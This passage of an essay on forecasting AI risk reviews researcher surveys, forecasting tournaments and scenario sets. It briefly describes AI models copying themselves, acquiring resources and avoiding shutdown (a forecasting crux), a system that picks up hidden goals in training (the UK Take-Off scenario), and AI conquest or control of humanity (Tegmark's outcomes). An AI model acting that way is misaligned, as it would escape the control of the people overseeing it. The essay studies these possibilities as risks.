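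Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe that edition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They sent the survey to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered each respondent $50, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk.

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is more than most definitions of AGI require. Respondents then estimated how "positive or negative" its overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run" by assigning probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

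The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. One respondent in ten gave it at least 25%. Yet 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% (about a third of the whole sample) still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Most researchers evidently do not have "no idea" in Hinton's sense, but they consider a very wide range of outcomes possible.

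Most respondents also expect AI itself to be hard to predict. In another part of the survey, 69% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would "frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans".

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly. In the basic version of the question, respondents gave the probability that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or cause people to lose power in a way that is about as lasting and severe. A second version specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, and a third set a limit of 100 years. Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random.

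| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The respondents nevertheless rated it higher, probably because naming a particular route made the outcome easier to imagine. Added detail makes a scenario more vivid even though it also makes it less likely.

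In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object to how the survey frames extinction and say that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. For a different survey, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers, "Our survey suggests not".

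The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something more likely. When Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven scenarios deserved concern over the next 30 years, the spread of false information ranked first, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Another possible bias is that people who fear AI were more eager to take part. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. That answers the charge of bias well, but it also weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert knowledge, since people could apparently arrive at it without having studied the question. The sample also had too few of some people who might know most, since researchers in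 industry, where the strongest systems are, were only 61% as likely to respond as the average.

### Two questions about automation

The survey asked in two ways when machines would surpass people at everything. One group gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, as defined above, and another for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

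An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. To find each date, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025 under the same title, gives the results of all three surveys.

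| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about a surgeon's day may have reminded people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not. Some may also have pictured physical work when answering one question but not the other.

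A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for particular years. The first group's answers implied that the chance would reach 50% in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years.

A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything in about 24 years, or in about 93, depending on how the question was worded. Averaging thousands of people's answers removes errors that point in different directions, but if the wording pushes everyone the same way, the average will be wrong too.

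Estimates of extinction risk may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. According to the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were similarly confused, because a person who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

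### The forecast for mathematics

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 specific tasks. One was to take a list of famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do this by 2050, the latest date for any of the tasks.

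In November 2026, three years after the survey, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This proof may not meet the condition about human input, but by then AI was also making progress on open problems with very little assistance. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or advanced 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

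The researchers were badly wrong about the date, but a single early success does not prove that their probabilities were unreasonable. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance by 2050 would have implied about a 7% chance within three years, which is low but not negligible.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. They distinguished "grind", in which more work reliably brings the goal closer, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knew how to predict when a mathematician would have the right idea. AI may blur this distinction, because a company that can try 4,000 problems at once may be able to estimate how many it will solve, even though it still cannot predict which ones.

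The researchers had also expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it solved such a problem. They seem to have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, an approach that had misled the Dartmouth organisers in the opposite direction.

Researchers have not always been too cautious. For 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, respondents to the later surveys gave later dates. More recently, progress seems mostly to have been faster than expected. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, wrote that the speed of progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Forecasters who are always surprised in the same direction should revise their predictions by more each time.

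### From errors about capability to errors about consequences

An error about when AI will be able to do something does not show that the 5% figure for an extremely bad outcome is wrong, because respondents gave that figure on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence exists, whenever it arrives.

The error is a reason to trust their other answers less. Capabilities are easier to predict than consequences, because researchers test new models every few months and see the results. If they misjudge capabilities by decades, they are unlikely to be more accurate about consequences, where they get almost no feedback. But being too slow to foresee the mathematics doesn't show whether they put the chance of catastrophe too high or too low.

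Timing can affect the outcome by limiting how long safety research has. A researcher who gave 5% because she expected that research to have until 2047 should probably raise her figure if she now expects it to have only a few years. Another might lower hers because she thinks AI that proves famous theorems will also help make AI safe.

There is another sign in the surveys that these answers respond weakly to evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, the year in which ChatGPT appeared, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In all three surveys, the median researcher also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being correct. These judgements may rest on considerations that the pace of progress does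 not affect. It is at least as likely that respondents got no evidence in those seven years about whether they were right.

### Experts on AI, not on society

A person who knows how to train a neural network has no special knowledge of how voters react to unemployment or how dictators lose power. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack both forecasting skill and expertise in non-technical factors. Their technical knowledge may also be patchy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to basic concepts of AI safety.

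Experts also disagree with one another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Hardly anyone chose a position in between. The Council thinks the split probably reflects a technical disagreement about whether better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power, which would keep it expensive. If so, answering this question about power requires both political scientists and engineers.

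Vincent Müller, who edited the journal issue in which the 2014 study appeared, went further in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), writing that there was "a serious question whether rigorous work is even possible at this point" and that such efforts risked looking like theology. He still thought the work worth doing, arguing that even a 3% chance that a plane will crash is reason enough to get off. Like Bostrom's similar defence, this argument assumes that somebody can estimate the probability.

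AI Impacts defends surveying AI researchers by arguing that any policy on AI implies a guess about its benefits and harms, and that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The survey also refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk of extinction seriously. But AI Impacts does not consider the numbers highly reliable, and says they are often a better reason to do further analysis urgently than to act on the exact figures.

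This defence works if people use the surveys as evidence of what researchers believe. The 5% figure shows that concern about extinction is common in the field, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation.

Surveys are more reliable when they ask researchers what they want, since no one else knows better. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress and 27% said the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the figures do not measure how far opinion has moved.

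## Forecasting tournaments on AI risk

Surveys of AI researchers collect opinions from people who know the technology but have no measured record as forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent four decades measuring how accurately different people forecast. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the work began in the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He asked 284 experts for tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics, then compared them with what happened. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

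Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock helped lead a team in a forecasting contest that a US intelligence research agency set up. Some of the team's volunteers were far more accurate than the rest and stayed so from year to year. He called the top 2% superforecasters. Most of the contest's questions resolved within about a year.

### How far ahead skill reaches

Tetlock doubts that this skill extends far into the future. In *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, he said that the accuracy of the experts he studied fell towards chance about five years out. He knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

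His later work gives a more mixed picture. In 2023 he and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing matters, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would move. Expertise may have helped with nuclear weapons because weapons programmes take years and need reactors or enrichment plants. The effects of advanced AI could come quickly, and forecasters have no earlier cases to study, so predicting those effects seems more like predicting border changes, where specialists did no better than generalists.

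Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, began a tournament with rules meant to work around these problems.

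### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, around 30 of them in AI. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next put people from both groups in mixed teams, and finally showed each team the forecasts and arguments of another team.

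The institute paid bonuses for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Paying for accuracy was harder, because a forecast about 2100 can't be checked until then. So for dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% might guess that the median superforecaster would say 0.5% and the median expert 3%. The organisers could score those two guesses as soon as the tournament ended.

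Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts, on the theory that they must think a question through carefully to predict where other careful people will end up. But someone who merely knows what the others tend to believe can earn the same reward, and the score does not directly reward honesty about one's own view. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which could explain their advantage without any special insight into AI.

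Participants judged the likelihood of two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
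| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Neither outcome includes a future in which AI takes control but leaves people alive. The surveys of researchers counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction, so their medians should be higher than the experts' 3% for extinction here, even if the two groups agreed completely.

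### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that knowledge of the subject and skill at forecasting would produce a shared estimate, but the estimates did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few minds changed even among the most active participants, who stood to earn money by persuading others.

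The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts and superforecasters differed in outlook as well as expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so the experts' median forecast is not a reliable guide to what specialists in general think. According to one participant, many of the superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

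After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive can explain only a small part of the gap.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease. Knowing a lot about neural networks gives someone no special reason to worry about nuclear war, so the pattern suggests that many participants were relying on a general sense of how fragile civilisation is. Learning about AI from their teams was unlikely to change that.

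### The accuracy check

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
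| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, in July 2025. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times that of the other group's. All four outcomes depended on how quickly AI improved, so they are closer to one test than to four. If they were independent, the difference would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

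The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology but were more accurate only on AI, so the results do not show that experts are better forecasters in general.

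Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant in either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. These assumptions had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that the median was more accurate than extending current trends.

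The institute had also hoped to learn whose view of extinction to trust. If the people who were most accurate about 2024 had mostly rated the risk from AI very low, or very high, that would have been a reason to lean toward their view. But the correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score a good deal and could hide a weak link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

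The Olympiad result gives the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. Anyone who chose 0.2% partly because AGI seemed remote should now move towards the estimate they gave for a world with AGI by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate for that world was 1%, still well below what the experts said before the test results came in.

### The search for questions that would change minds

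In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the 11 "sceptical" ones were superforecasters. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 25%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The institute reported medians of 20% and 0.12% after the project.

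The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Each person stated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then believe about the risk. Today's estimate should be the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances:

risk now = *p* × (risk if yes) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if no)

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described one of the best cruxes. The question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave a "yes" about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. These figures imply that a "no" would lower their estimate only to about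 0.09%.

Another crux for the concerned group was whether major powers would fight a war lasting at least a year, possibly because such a war would push governments to invest heavily in military AI. Karger said that even the best short-term question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

He did not think a lack of effort explained this. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he judged that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments. Rosenberg (2025) later published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

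The two sides' forecasts on two other questions were closer than their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of such a disaster at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

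Karger concluded that the groups disagreed mainly about how soon the danger would come and how well societies cope with threats in general. If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, a risk of about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their figure of 0.12%. Part of the difference arises because the 30% covers a wider set of disasters. To explain the rest, the sceptics must believe that this century, in which they expect AI to overtake people at nearly all cognitive work, will be much safer than the centuries after it. That is possible if institutions hold AI in check for a long time before they fail, but no question that resolves by 2030 could test it.

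### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single tournament records what people thought at one moment, and the 2022 tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves over three years. In the eighth wave, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists for the first time updated an earlier forecast, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

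The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, included another question about catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

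| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate should lie between the two rows, depending on how likely the expert thinks each world is. The 12% from 2022 is higher than both, but LEAP has a different and larger group of experts, so this does not show that experts have become less worried. The fivefold difference between the rows also does not measure how much danger faster progress alone adds, because a world with rapid progress might also have a fiercer arms race, which would be dangerous in its own right.

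Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's estimate was 35%. People can estimate the chance of such an event from past cyberattacks, industrial accidents and power failures. The large disagreements in 2022 and 2023 were about disasters with no such record.

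If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also sees about a one in four chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The latest published wave, the tenth, covers benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, with rapid progress, forecasters expect over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

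LEAP's early forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, a panellist who writes about AGI, had forecast that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most panellists forecast less, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

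Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. They deserve only modest credit for this, because anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have made the same prediction. Their record does show that someone can badly misjudge what AI will be able to do and still be right about its effects over the next year or two.

### Using the numbers

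The usual argument for stating a probability is that decisions imply one anyway, and this applies to these forecasts too. Karger told 80,000 Hours that people in congressional debates assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone says what probability they start from.

Forecasts from large groups also have a good record on questions whose outcomes can be checked. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

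The institute asked participants in the 2022 tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, perhaps because they thought work on AI was underfunded at the time. A funder could have followed this advice without deciding whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate.

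One objection to these forecasts is that their decimal places suggest more precision than they have. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, but it was 0.225% among those who answered the later survey. The experts' 3% comes from 29 people, and the median among the five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores was 0.24%, less than a tenth of that figure.

Karger concedes that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. The nearly millionfold drop in college graduates' estimates shows how much the presentation of a question can matter. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by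 a factor of 1,000, more than the entire gap between the sceptical and concerned groups.

Forecasts can also mislead when people misinterpret the numbers. In LEAP's first wave, panellists estimated what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario had come closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented these estimates as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share can differ greatly from a probability. A share of 25% might mean a one in four chance that everyone will choose the scenario, or near certainty that a quarter of the panel will.

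Better forecasters may not solve these problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Nobody can give an AI or a superforecaster feedback on forecasts of human extinction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that the people with the best records on AI earned them by extending technical trends, while politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Forecasters have a worse record on those subjects.

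The figures are safest to use for choices that would be sensible anywhere in the range, such as funding more safety research. They help much less with choices that have serious drawbacks. For example, delaying advanced AI by ten years would also delay the longer lives that LEAP's forecasters expect from it. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could think the delay worthwhile if it made AI much safer, while someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would probably reject it. No result due before 2030 is likely to resolve their disagreement.

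## Sets of scenarios for a world with advanced AI

Participants in forecasting tournaments must assign a probability to every outcome. Many people who study AI decline to do that for its effects on humanity, but they still describe possible effects in detail. They usually write several scenarios so that readers will not mistake any one for a prediction.

Scenario writers who leave out probabilities usually cite deep uncertainty. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four paths for AI without assigning probabilities. The experts consulted for it had little confidence in their ability to predict how fast AI would improve. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, also leaves out likelihoods, arguing that more data and calculation cannot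 resolve this kind of uncertainty.

A planner can choose well without probabilities if one plan does better than its rivals in every scenario. The choice is harder when no plan does. Suppose a cautious plan is worth 5 units in each of five scenarios, while a bold plan is worth 9 in four of them and loses 20 in the fifth. A planner who goes by average results should prefer the cautious plan only if the fifth scenario has more than about a 14% chance, so choosing between the plans implies a view about that chance.

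### Crossing two uncertainties

Herman Kahn developed scenario writing at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and planners at the oil company Shell made it popular in business. In the simplest version, planners list the forces that will shape the future, pick the two that are most important and most uncertain, and choose two opposite outcomes for each. Combining these outcomes gives a grid of four worlds. The planners write a story for each world, then ask how their plans would fare in it.

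The futurist Jamais Cascio made such a grid in 2023 for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. He asked whether people in 2040 will be able to say no to AI, and whether AI will be able to refuse illegal or unethical orders from people.

| | AI can refuse | AI cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **People can refuse** | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| **People cannot refuse** | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

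Cascio thought "And Then It Got Worse" was depressingly close to the present. The names are memorable, and the grid includes whether a machine will disobey a bad order, which forecasts of capability leave out. But it covers nothing else, so two worlds in the same cell could differ completely in how many people have jobs or which country leads in AI. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) sorts scenarios by progress in AI and the readiness of the workforce, but leaves out whether machines will disobey bad orders.

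### The British government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wanted to cover more than two uncertainties. In 2023 it worked with over 70 experts to pick five: how capable AI will be, who will have access to it, how safe it will be, how widely people will use it, and how countries will get on. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

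For the 2026 update, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because AI could be widely used without replacing many workers. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high score for jobs means AI replaces many workers, and a high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
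|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Comparing the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios shows why the method is useful. AI has the same abilities in both, and can do most of the work that people do remotely. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, companies use AI to produce more, and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, companies replace their staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Knowing exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore not be enough to tell which scenario to expect.

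Officials stress-test a policy by imagining it carried out in each world. A plan to fund hospitals from income tax would work in Augmented Growth but run short of money in Transformation Economy, where income-tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises. An official who noticed this could prepare another source of money now, without deciding which world is more likely. The office also suggests working backwards from a future that ministers want to find the steps that would lead to it.

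The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extending each to more extreme conditions. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry to find out whether the scenarios were credible. Assuming high capability saved effort, but it meant nobody tested what would happen if a hospital cut staff in expectation of AI that then took longer than expected to arrive.

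### What a small set leaves out

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios cover very few of them. In the office's only scenario where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, security and international cooperation both have the lowest score. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, and its makers ignore the warning signs because they are racing China. Officials who read all five scenarios might conclude that very capable AI is bound to be out of control, but the office chose to combine high capability with low security and did not find that one leads to the other. A scenario with a score of 5 for both would also be a useful test, because a government might then have to decide who gets to command a system that obeys perfectly.

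The selection can also go out of date. In Slow Burn, the office's lowest estimate of progress, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but remains poor at producing new insights. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, so the estimate was already too low for that field. The office had raised its lowest estimate once before, when it turned the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" into Slow Burn because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively.

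The OECD's four scenarios differ only in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and thought it ruled out none of them. Evidence since then has ruled out a stall at the 2025 level. In "Progress Slows", AI in 2030 can quickly do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and public models had roughly reached that point by November 2026. Scenarios that vary only one factor are easier to check in this way, but they don't help planners work out what governments and companies will do with the technology.

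### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Official scenarios run to 2030 and briefly consider 2040. The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, looked much further ahead in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which described twelve possible outcomes. The institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. The outcomes can be sorted by who holds control.

| Who holds control | Outcomes |
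|---|---|
| A superintelligence, with people still alive | Benevolent dictator, protector god, gatekeeper, zookeeper |
| AIs, after people are gone | Conquerors, descendants |
| People | Enslaved god, 1984, reversion |
| No single group | Libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia |
| Nobody | Self-destruction |

The benevolent dictator runs society openly by strict rules that most people accept. The protector god hides so well that many people doubt it exists. The gatekeeper interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions. In "1984", a surveillance state bans research into superintelligence, and in "reversion", people return to living much as the Amish do. In the two utopias, people live alongside cyborgs and uploads, which are human minds running on computers. The libertarian utopia also has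 superintelligences, and property rights keep the peace. The egalitarian utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income.

Who is in control in these scenarios tells us little about how well people live. The protector god and the zookeeper both have complete power over people, but people are happy under one and miserable under the other. People control the enslaved god, and Conn notes that the results could be good or bad depending on who those people are. Research that keeps AI obedient would therefore help to avoid some of the twelve outcomes but make others more likely, including some that most people would hate.

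Tegmark assumes that each outcome could last, and works out very little about how the world would get there. His list is most useful for asking people what they want. It is little use for predicting what will happen, because it gives no reason why an AI would become a zookeeper rather than a conqueror.

### Hanson's *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Vinge's talk of an unknowable future, devoted *The Age of Em* (2016) to working out what would follow from a single large assumption. He assumes that people will learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer before they find any other way to build human-level AI. He calls such a copy an em, short for emulation.

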